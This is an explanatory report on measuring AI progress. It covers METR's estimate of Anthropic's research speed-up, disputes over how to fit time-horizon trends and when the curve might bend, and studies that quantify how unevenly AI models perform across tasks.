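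METR says its estimate could be too high because the baseline may have been slow and because the AECI favors tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's data give some support to the worry about the baseline, since the record barely moved in the year after GPT-4, but METR's main comparison period starts in March 2024, when that year was nearly over. METR says the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates have recently risen further and because the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

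Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which is about 100 pages long. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to disclose that the redactions affected them, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

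According to Chan and Huamani, METR takes donations but no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it model access and free tokens. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. It isn't clear whether that interest would favor a faster or slower result, because a fast pace could both attract investors and alarm regulators.

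### Public models and unreleased ones

Anthropic's own figure for the speed-up has been rising. According to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, put it at 1.5 times or more but did not claim a doubling. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's report gave 1.9. All three values come from one company's index, with newer models added each time, so they are not independent measurements. METR's interval includes all three.

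The distinction between 1.5 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy refers to a "dramatic acceleration" in its research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading the report that the company seems to have crossed that threshold already. But such a rule needs a unit, and the index has none, so the same models could give 1.5 or 2.5 on a slightly different scale.

METR's higher figure rests on three models that the public had not seen, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Though few, these models matter because they help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting speedup. If Anthropic had been gaining 13 points a year, gained 12 extra points at once in April with Mythos Preview, and then went back to 13 a year, its total over the twelve months would be 25 points, or 1.9 times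 the old rate. A lasting increase to 25 points a year would give the same total. After April, however, the two histories would diverge by one point a month, so telling them apart requires models released well after the jump.

Those later data points come from unreleased models. A public model is plotted at its release date, but an unreleased model can only be plotted at the date when its developers finished it or began to use it. If the chart mixed the two kinds of date, the newest models would appear too early. A three-month shift would add about 3 points, or a quarter, to a year's growth at the old rate. That error would be noticeable, but it couldn't produce a factor of 1.9 by itself.

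Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check that uses none of Anthropic's internal data. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 to 146.9, or 12.9 points a year. The rate since then depends on which model is used as the endpoint.

| Last model in the series | Date | ECI | Points a year since Sonnet 4.5 | Multiple of the earlier rate |
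|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 22 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 18 | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 24 | 1.9 |

With the last row, the public data match METR's estimate almost exactly, which is partly luck. If the new Bayesian method added a point to Fable 5.2's score, the multiple would be 1.8. Some of the growth also came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. When Sonnet 4.5 appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5 was 3 points ahead of it, and by June Anthropic held the record. Without those 3 points, which were progress for Anthropic but not for the frontier, the multiple for Fable 5 falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

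Fable 5.2, released four days after METR's report, weakens the case that the public record shows a single jump. If Anthropic had returned to its old pace after the spring jump, its score would have risen from Fable 5's 162.5 in June to about 168 by November. Fable 5.2 scored 6 points above that. Even if this was a second jump, jumps of that size every six months would amount to a faster trend.

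## Different curves fitted to the same data

The choice of the first model in a series changes doubling times just as much as the choice of the last model changed the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up based on public scores.

### Where the line starts

METR gave three doubling times in its January 2026 update, one for each starting date. The last column shows what a 5-hour horizon would become after two years at each rate.

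| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 5-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 66 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 238 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1,470 hours |

All three lines end with the same models. If growth had been steady, the starting date would hardly affect the doubling time, so the shorter doubling times from later starting dates are some evidence of a speed-up. But when a line is fitted to fewer models, each one affects its slope more, and METR published no margin of error for the 89-day figure. METR's 95% interval for the line from 2023 is 107 to 161 days. The 196-day figure uses old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR didn't rerun them on its new tasks.

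A doubling time calculated from two models can change substantially with the length of the window. METR put the time horizon of GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, at 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. Starting instead from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, gives 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or one every 113 days. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and the table shows both calculations for each end of that interval.

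| Starting model | Opus 4.5 at 170 min | Opus 4.5 at 320 min | Opus 4.5 at 729 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 176 days | 151 days | 128 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 182 days | 113 days | 76 days |

The same uncertainty about one model moves the longer estimate by 48 days and the shorter one by 106. Splitting 2025 into smaller pieces makes the estimates less reliable. The horizon doubled every 89 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 (214 minutes, 7 August) and every 188 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. Someone could cite the first pair as evidence that progress was speeding up and the second as evidence that it had fallen back to its old rate.

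Test software also affects the measured rate of progress. METR moved its tests from its own platform, Vivaria, to one called Inspect, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. As a result, the doubling time calculated from those two models fell from 113 days to 102.

Forecasters have to pick one of these windows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with no extra chips or staff. One condition is that AI takes over research tasks fast enough, which the paper expresses as a ratio that must exceed 1. Tadepalli uses the 131-day doubling time, because it covers the period in which companies have applied frontier AI to research, and gets a ratio of 3.45. The same formula gives 2.3 with 196 days and 5.1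 with 89. The condition therefore holds at all three central estimates. The choice of window matters more for most forecasts, because they predict a date.

### Few points and flexible curves

A straight line has two adjustable numbers, and a curve that can bend has at least three. When the data cover only a handful of AI models, the extra number can end up fitting the measurement error in one of them.

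Suppose a forecaster has horizons for only GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and wants to predict the horizon on 1 January 2028. The forecaster could draw a straight line on a logarithmic axis from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, or fit a quadratic, a curve with one steady bend, that passes exactly through all three points.

| Opus 4.5's horizon | Straight line, 2028 | Quadratic, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 min | 58 hours | 46 hours |
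| 320 min | 180 hours | 3,400 hours |
| 729 min | 780 hours | 900,000 hours |

Across the range that METR considered plausible for a single model, the straight-line forecast varies 13-fold and the quadratic forecast about 20,000-fold. At the bottom of the range, the quadratic bends slightly downward. The quadratic fits the three points perfectly in every row, so the perfect fit can't show whether progress is accelerating.

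Real analyses use more models, but not many more. METR's January update covered 14 models, 11 of which had set records, several within months of one another. The usual fitting method weights every point equally, so a year with eight records gets four times the total weight of a year with two.

Frequent releases also raise the record, because the highest score among several equally good models tends to be an overestimate. If the errors are independent, the best of two models scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of eight scores 1.42 above it. Kwa gives errors of a factor of two in either direction as METR's historical norm, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. Going from two models to eight would then raise the record by about 0.4 doublings with no real progress. The actual effect should be smaller, because all the models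 take the same tasks and share some of the error. This increase also happens only once, unless releases keep getting more frequent.

### Epoch AI's eight curves

The best protection against overfitting is to test each curve on results that weren't used to fit it. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure, with capability *y* as a function of time *t* in years.

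| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *a* + *bt* | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that join | A change of pace on some date, if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Slight, slowing acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steady acceleration |
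| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | Acceleration set by *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Pace grows by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite capability on a set date |

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted all eight curves to the models released up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with the results of later models. It then added the next model and repeated this. It had chosen in advance to judge the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months. It also reran the ranking after leaving out single data points or stretches of a tenth of the data. Epoch AI counted the overall winner among the best performers, along with any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of those reruns.

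Progress on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index had sped up compared with a single straight line. The reasoning split fit the three best overall, but not by enough for Epoch AI to settle on a precise growth rate.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on work like that. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change in slope reliably. So the straight line could mean progress on this kind of coding never sped up, or the series starts too late to show it.

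The comparison is careful, but the choice of curves limits what it could find. Epoch AI's five smooth curves could bend upward but not downward, and none was an S-curve. The study can therefore distinguish steady progress from acceleration, but it is poorly suited to detecting a gradual slowdown. The reasoning split benefited from hindsight. The test fitted the curve without the later scores, but the curve's designers in 2026 already knew that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for a type of model that nobody had released.

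The time window also matters. Epoch AI measured acceleration against a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onward, so the comparison begins around the year when hardly any model beat GPT-4. The three measures follow many of the same models through the same months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

### Four shapes that agree about the past

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) used one Bayesian model of METR's results to estimate together each AI model's ability, each task's difficulty, and a curve for how ability grows with release date. METR, by contrast, first estimates each model's horizon and then draws a line through the estimates. Moss's model allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

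Moss tried four growth curves. The linear one corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, the quadratic bends upward, the power law can bend either way, and the saturating curve levels off. All four fitted about equally well. They differed by at most about 6 points on a standard measure of how well a model predicts left-out results, and their calibration was nearly identical, but their forecasts were very different.

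| Curve | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

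The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which associates it with an AI that can fully automate coding. The dates from the linear and quadratic fits are 10 months apart for a one-month threshold and 31 months apart for the 125-year threshold. Moss thinks even these intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human times as exact.

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. Bayesian analysis starts from a range of plausible dates and uses the data to narrow it, but METR's data left the range almost unchanged. The data were more informative about whether growth was slower than exponential. The power law allowed for this, but the fit gave it no support.

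A METR researcher noted in the comments that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit that longer record best. Moss refitted the curves to all the data, and they came out even closer together, within about 3 points. The longer record also had a kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss had wanted to test a line with a break around the time of o1, the kind of curve that did best in Epoch AI's comparison, but did not do so.

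The definition of success moved the dates as much as the choice of curve did. An 80% success rate can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The random task is the stricter test, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. Using the random task delays the one-month horizon by 11 months on the quadratic curve and 20 months on the linear one. The size of this effect is disputed. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models, while Moss's were far shorter.

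### The case for an S-curve

Growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the lower half of an S-curve, which steepens until its midpoint and then levels off. METR rejects this shape for its chart because it sees no sign that growth is slowing. It adds that when the data cover only the lower half, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani disagreed. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons, in minutes, of METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, so on their fit, growth in minutes had begun to slow before they wrote.

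An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR's time-horizon estimates on its older tasks were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so a curve with its midpoint between those dates has a midpoint near 100 minutes and a ceiling near 200. If that curve also passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, it closely fits the estimates for 2025 models.

The S-curve fits earlier models badly. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 6 seconds, where METR measured about 5 minutes. This miss barely affects the fit because Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes. A 20% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 1,200 to the total, while missing GPT-4's 5 minutes entirely adds less than 30. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon instead, so an estimate of one tenth the measured value counts the same for a 2019 model as for a 2025 one. The S-curve's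 average squared error was 27 and that of METR's exponential was 340, but this mostly shows that each method does well on the errors it was designed to reduce. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

Their second model is based on a proposed mechanism in which an AI model's horizon is the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and the reasoning added to it, and each follows its own S-curve. The curve for language models reaches its midpoint in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning reaches its midpoint in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. On this account, the long exponential trend came from one technology taking over as gains from another slowed, and it will end without a new breakthrough.

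Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which several S-curves of equal steepness multiply together. Growth in this version starts out exponential, slows as each component passes its midpoint, and finally stops. The growth rate can only fall, because the logarithm of each S-curve bends downward everywhere, and so does their sum. METR's measured growth rate rose in 2024, though. The fitted model can reproduce a rise because it switches reasoning on partway through, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

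Later measurements conflicted with the single S-curve almost immediately. The paper's data stop just before Opus 4.5, for which METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes on the older tasks in December 2025. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was then 11 hours 59 minutes. METR (2026), a research note on how analysis choices affect that figure, combined the harshest adjustments by removing all public tasks and correcting for noise in the human times. The lowest estimate was 5 hours 9 minutes, about one and a half times the S-curve's ceiling.

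The two-part model is harder to test, because its plateau begins two months after METR's regular series ended. Other measures did not flatten in the second half of 2026. The best public score on the ECI rose 11.5 points between June and November, and METR found in its November evaluations that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But neither result measures hours on METR's older tasks, which is what the model forecasts.

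Ge and colleagues list substantial limits to their analysis. They judged every curve on the data they had used to fit it, and their models have more adjustable numbers than METR's. They assume that the technologies' effects multiply, and they consider only two technologies. They present the result as an alternative that deserves consideration, not as a forecast. A version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

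Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that anyone who expects a plateau before a particular level should either model the causes, such as data-center growth and the speed of algorithmic progress, or admit that they are guessing. For those who are guessing, the essay recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time tend to last longer. It puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%, which is what the simplest form of the rule gives for a seven-year-old trend (2 divided by 9). The writer doubts that the rule's assumptions mean anything for AI. Ge and colleagues meet part of the essay's demand by proposing a mechanism, but their only reason to think that reasoning has a nearby ceiling is the shape of the curve they fitted.

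### Must the horizon become infinite?

Another argument, which does not depend on the current data, is that the curve must eventually bend upward. Suppose that one day AI can do every task that people can, however long. It would then succeed at least half the time at every length, so its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

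Kwa calls this a good argument in his note for METR. Todd argues in practical terms that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to carry on for several months.

The argument doesn't determine when the bend begins. In the following example, the horizon first doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes slightly less time than the one before.

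| Each doubling is shorter by | First three doublings take | Horizon becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 months | Never |
| 2% | 11.8 months | 16.7 years |
| 5% | 11.4 months | 6.7 years |
| 10% | 10.8 months | 3.3 years |

After the first three doublings, the slowest and fastest rows are about five weeks apart. At that speed, five weeks of progress change the horizon by a little over 20%, while METR's error has been a factor of two in either direction. So today's data can barely distinguish "never" from "in three years". Kwa reports the same problem in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, where changing one setting, which controls how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

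Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies equations in which the speed of improvement depends on the current level of capability, *A*. If the speed is proportional to *A*, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to *A* raised to any power above 1, capability becomes infinite on a definite date. If it is proportional to *A* × log *A*, growth is a double exponential, which is faster than exponential but finite on every date. This is the same shape as the "exponential" that Epoch AI fitted to the logarithm of METR's horizons. A good fit for that curve would therefore show acceleration without implying any date at which the horizon becomes infinite.

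Ord adds that if better AI produces better AI, capability can become infinite only when the time for one round of improvement shrinks rapidly toward zero. As long as each generation of models takes some minimum time to build and test, every round adds a finite amount.

A time horizon can become infinite without an infinite amount of anything else because of how METR defines it. In METR's equation, the horizon in minutes is 2^(*a*/*b*), where *b* measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With *a* fixed at 6, lowering *b* from 0.75 to 0.5 to 0.25 raises the horizon from 256 minutes to 68 hours to 280,000 hours, while success on a 64-minute task rises from 82% to 95% to 99%. As *b* approaches zero, the horizon goes to infinity, but the model gets only somewhat more reliable at any given task. The horizon could become infinite within a release or two.

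Some people doubt that skills transfer from shorter tasks to longer ones as the argument requires. One reader replied to Todd that a junior software developer who can finish multiweek tasks is not automatically as good as a senior developer at planning and leading a project of a million lines of code. Kwa cautions that nobody has defined what a very long horizon means. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but METR's tasks don't, so it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's feedback along the way.

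### What changed in 2024

Whichever curve is right, both the ECI and METR's horizons rose faster from some point in 2024. Epoch AI favors reasoning models as the explanation, but it warns that several things changed within the same few months. Companies let models use more computing power while answering, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning in training, and had models write out long reasoning before answering. The break in the trend line doesn't show which of these changes mattered most.

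The best estimate for the kink in the ECI is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, but the method of fitting can account for most of the gap. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models in September and rises 8 points a year faster. If the steeper line is extended backward, the two meet about seven months earlier, in February. A fit that forces the lines to join therefore has to turn upward before the jump. Since a sudden jump in the autumn would produce an estimated kink in the spring, the spring estimate is weak evidence for an earlier cause.

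*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on questions from 43 benchmarks without chain of thought (CoT), the working that a model writes out before it answers. This helps separate the effect of written reasoning from improvement in the underlying models. GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes with 50% reliability, and this time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. METR lets models reason and use tools, and its horizons have doubled every four to seven months. The difference fits the view that written reasoning supplied much of the extra speed, but doesn't prove it, because the two studies use different tasks and a model that can't write anything down can't do most of METR's software work at all. The yearly doubling without CoT is slow for this field, but it counts against the claim by Ge and colleagues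 that the underlying models had largely stopped improving.

WeirdML gives limited support to the same conclusion, since progress stayed steady on this benchmark, which rewards neither tool use nor long sequences of attempts. The concentration of the speed-up in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, also supports it.

Part of the break on METR's chart may still come from its scale. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, and o1 reached 40 minutes that December. Most of that increase was across the flat region Nguyen and Fithian found, so any trend line starting in early 2024 has an unusually easy stretch near its beginning. The flat region can't explain the break in the ECI, which doesn't use human working time.

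The explanations lead to different predictions. If the faster trend came from companies moving computing power into reinforcement learning, it has a limit. A company that uses 1% of its training compute this way can increase that share tenfold only twice before it reaches 100%, and further growth would then depend on the total supply of chips. The ECI shows no such slowdown so far. But by late 2026 Anthropic was also using AI heavily in its own research, which could have offset a slowdown in the gains from shifting compute.

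## Uneven performance across tasks

The faster progress since 2024 came mostly in programming and mathematics, though the coding benchmark WeirdML showed no acceleration. An average over many tests can therefore rise quickly while some abilities barely improve, so it is a poor guide to how well a model will do on a particular task.

Researchers noticed that machines' abilities were uneven long before language models existed. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation to Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and far more for low-level perception, which people manage without effort. In 2020, GPT-3 could learn complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

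### Consultants with and without GPT-4

The word "jagged" entered the field through an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023). The consultants first did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts.

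About half of the consultants did 18 tasks on developing a new product, which required ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The researchers judged these tasks to be within GPT-4's abilities. The other half used figures and interviews to work on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Senior staff at the firm designed both assignments to resemble the consultants' normal work.

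| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks, share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product tasks, average quality grade | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Product tasks, time | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Business problem, correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem, coherence grade | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Business problem, time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |

People with AI completed 12.2% more product tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. On the business problem, they were right about 65% of the time, 19 percentage points less often than people without AI. But their answers were graded as more coherent, so a manager who judged the reports by how well they read would have preferred the less accurate group.

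The group with the prompt guide did worst on the business problem, scoring 11 points below the other AI group. That gap is only about 1.8 standard errors, so chance could explain it. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between consultants with and without AI.

The experiment shows that a task can look like ordinary work to an expert and still be something AI doesn't do well. It doesn't show how common such tasks are, because the researchers used only one, chosen to fit this description. It also measured people working with AI, so the drop in correct answers depends on both GPT-4's mistakes and the consultants' willingness to accept them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues concluded that the consultants relied on GPT-4 too much.

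The paper circulated in September 2023, and a journal published it in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026). By then GPT-4 was long out of date, so the best models may now be able to solve the particular business problem.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the idea its other name, "jagged intelligence". O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, dates the term to a message Karpathy wrote on 25 July 2024. He was describing models that solve complex mathematics problems but fail very easy ones, and his example was a model that rated 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the paper on the experiment, replied three minutes later with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the paper before.

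The frontier in the consultant study separates tasks where AI helps a person from tasks where it does harm, while Karpathy's phrase describes only the model. A model can be bad at a task without harming people who know to ignore its output.

### Turning unevenness into a number

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure jaggedness in January 2026. A tester first chooses a list of abilities, and the team describes three kinds of list. Cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, come from psychology and number only ten to twenty, but a high score on one may not predict usefulness. Practical skills, such as coding and writing, are easier for users to interpret, but a full list can have about 14,000 entries. The tasks that people actually give to AI matter most to policymakers, but that list changes constantly and always reflects past use.

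The tester then compares the model with people on each task by calculating a z-score, (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *x* is the model's score, *μ* is the average human score and *σ* is the standard deviation of human scores. Morris and colleagues clip the z-scores at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that one extreme superhuman result doesn't outweigh the rest. The clipped scores together are the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index, *J*. A model has a *J* of 0 if its z-score is the same on every task, whether that score is high or low.

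One worked example uses the 2025 AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC puzzle benchmarks.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
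| *J* | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

With only two tests, *J* is half the distance between the z-scores. It fell by 0.6 from one Gemini model to the next because the newer one improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics. Morris and colleagues interpret this as Gemini becoming smoother and present the numbers as an illustration.

Much of the fall comes from the tests' maximum scores. A perfect AIME score gives a z-score of only 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics result could rise by only about 0.5, while its puzzle result could rise by 2.6. Any model that gets everything right on both tests will have a *J* of 0.47, however uneven it is on harder material. Saturation therefore makes models look more even, just as it makes progress look slower.

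*J* also depends on which people the models are compared with. The AIME average comes from contestants strong enough to qualify, while the puzzle average comes from a broader group. If the AIME baseline were instead ordinary adults, with an assumed average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, both models' mathematics scores would reach the limit of 3, and *J* would be 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one. *J* would still fall from the older model to the newer one, but its level would change by more than a third.

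Morris and colleagues want developers to publish a profile and an index with each model, and to recalculate them during training to see which methods make a model more uneven. They also ask researchers to score older models for comparison. They recommend measuring the unevenness that users experience as well as the unevenness in test results, because users may phrase requests badly or work on tasks that no benchmark covers. Giving a model tools, such as a calculator, also changes its profile.

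### Eight dimensions of six systems

A larger attempt, *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026), collected 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, followed written rubrics to rate from 0 to 5 how heavily each question drew on each of 18 mental capabilities. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the models' ratings disagreed. They merged the other 16 into eight dimensions because difficult questions tend to demand several abilities at once.

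A form of item response theory then estimated the level of demand each system could meet in each dimension. A system fails a question more often when its weakest required ability falls short of the question's demand, though strength in other abilities compensates a little. The table gives the average over six systems from Google and OpenAI.

| Dimension | Estimated capability | Accuracy on questions that need it |
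|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 5.6 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.1 | 65% |
| Language | 4.0 | 59% |
| Information integration and control | 3.7 | 59% |
| Episodic memory | 3.2 | 56% |
| Action planning and simulation | 2.0 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.2 | 57% |
| Object permanence | 0.3 | 46% |

All six systems had nearly the same pattern, with high scores for knowledge, language and social understanding and low scores for planning and for reasoning about actions and objects. Scores varied much less between systems than between dimensions.

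The estimates vary far more than the raw accuracies, so most of the visible unevenness comes from the statistical model. Almost every question needs some language and some knowledge, so accuracy for language is nearly the same as accuracy on the whole set, and only the model can separate the contributions. Prunty and colleagues checked this separation on 20 simulated test-takers with known abilities and recovered the shape of their profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92. But the simulated test-takers followed the same equations used to analyze them, and real systems may not fit those equations.

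The highest and lowest estimates in the table are also the least certain. The method had the most trouble distinguishing the three weakest dimensions from the others. No question reached a demand of 5, so the estimate of 5.6 for knowledge is higher than anything the test could check directly. The six systems also include small, cheap models such as GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o-mini, so the averages don't describe the frontier in late 2026.

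Comparisons between systems in the same dimension are more reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning, and the next best system scored 2.37. The systems scored similarly on knowledge and language. The strongest model therefore led mainly because of planning, which is weak in the others, though it was still poor at reasoning about objects. The researchers also asked 410 employees which abilities their work needed, and planning was among the most important for nearly every activity.

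### Clocks, robots and whether the gaps are closing

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI won gold at the mathematics olympiad but reads analog clocks correctly only about half the time. In 2024, AI had won silver at the olympiad. The clock test has 720 questions on 180 clock designs, according to VentureBeat. Each result is the best in the field on its test, and the two may come from different systems, so the contrast describes AI in general better than it describes any one model.

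Performance is even more uneven in robotics. Robots succeed at 89.4% of the manipulation tasks in RLBench, a software simulation, but at 12% of real household tasks. But a weak area can improve quickly. Success on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs, rose from about 12% to 66.3%, which is within 6 percentage points of human performance.

The fall in *J* for Gemini suggests that its performance is becoming less uneven on two tests. But in *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) thinks that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps rising while every model still makes basic mistakes somewhere. He offers this as an observation, without data. He adds that people see slow or fast progress depending on whether they judge AI by its worst or best results.

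Part of the disagreement could come from the scale. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of one kind of task and 50% of another, and its successor reaches 99% and 80%.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong skill | 90% | 99% |
| Weak skill | 50% | 80% |
| Gap in percentage points | 40 | 19 |
| Gap in logits | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Errors on the weak skill for each error on the strong one | 5 | 20 |

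The model's performance across tasks has become much more even when measured in percentage points, but more uneven when measured in logits or by the ratio of its error rates. Claims that unevenness is shrinking or growing therefore need to specify the unit, as do claims about acceleration.

### Why an average score can mislead a user

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats jaggedness as an information problem. Users care how well a model does the task at hand but usually know only its overall score. Gans compares the model to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it has mastered. Between pylons, the model has to guess from what it knows nearby, and its guesses get less reliable as the gap widens, just as planks sag more over a longer span.

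Half of the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters, so an engineer would calculate an average of 5 meters. But a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Someone who would accept spans of up to 6 meters and trusted the engineer's figure would have a worse crossing than expected.

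In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the right answer changes along the line like a random walk, so neighboring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not. The AI knows the answers at randomly scattered points, *λ* of them per unit of length, and fills in the rest by drawing straight lines between them. At a distance *d* into a gap of length *X*, its expected squared error is

*σ*² = *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*

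Within a gap of length *X*, the error is zero at the edges, largest in the middle, and *X*/6 on average. Gaps average 1/*λ* in length, but a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap, so the gap around it averages 2/*λ*. The expected error is therefore 1/(3*λ*), twice the average error in a gap of length 1/*λ*.

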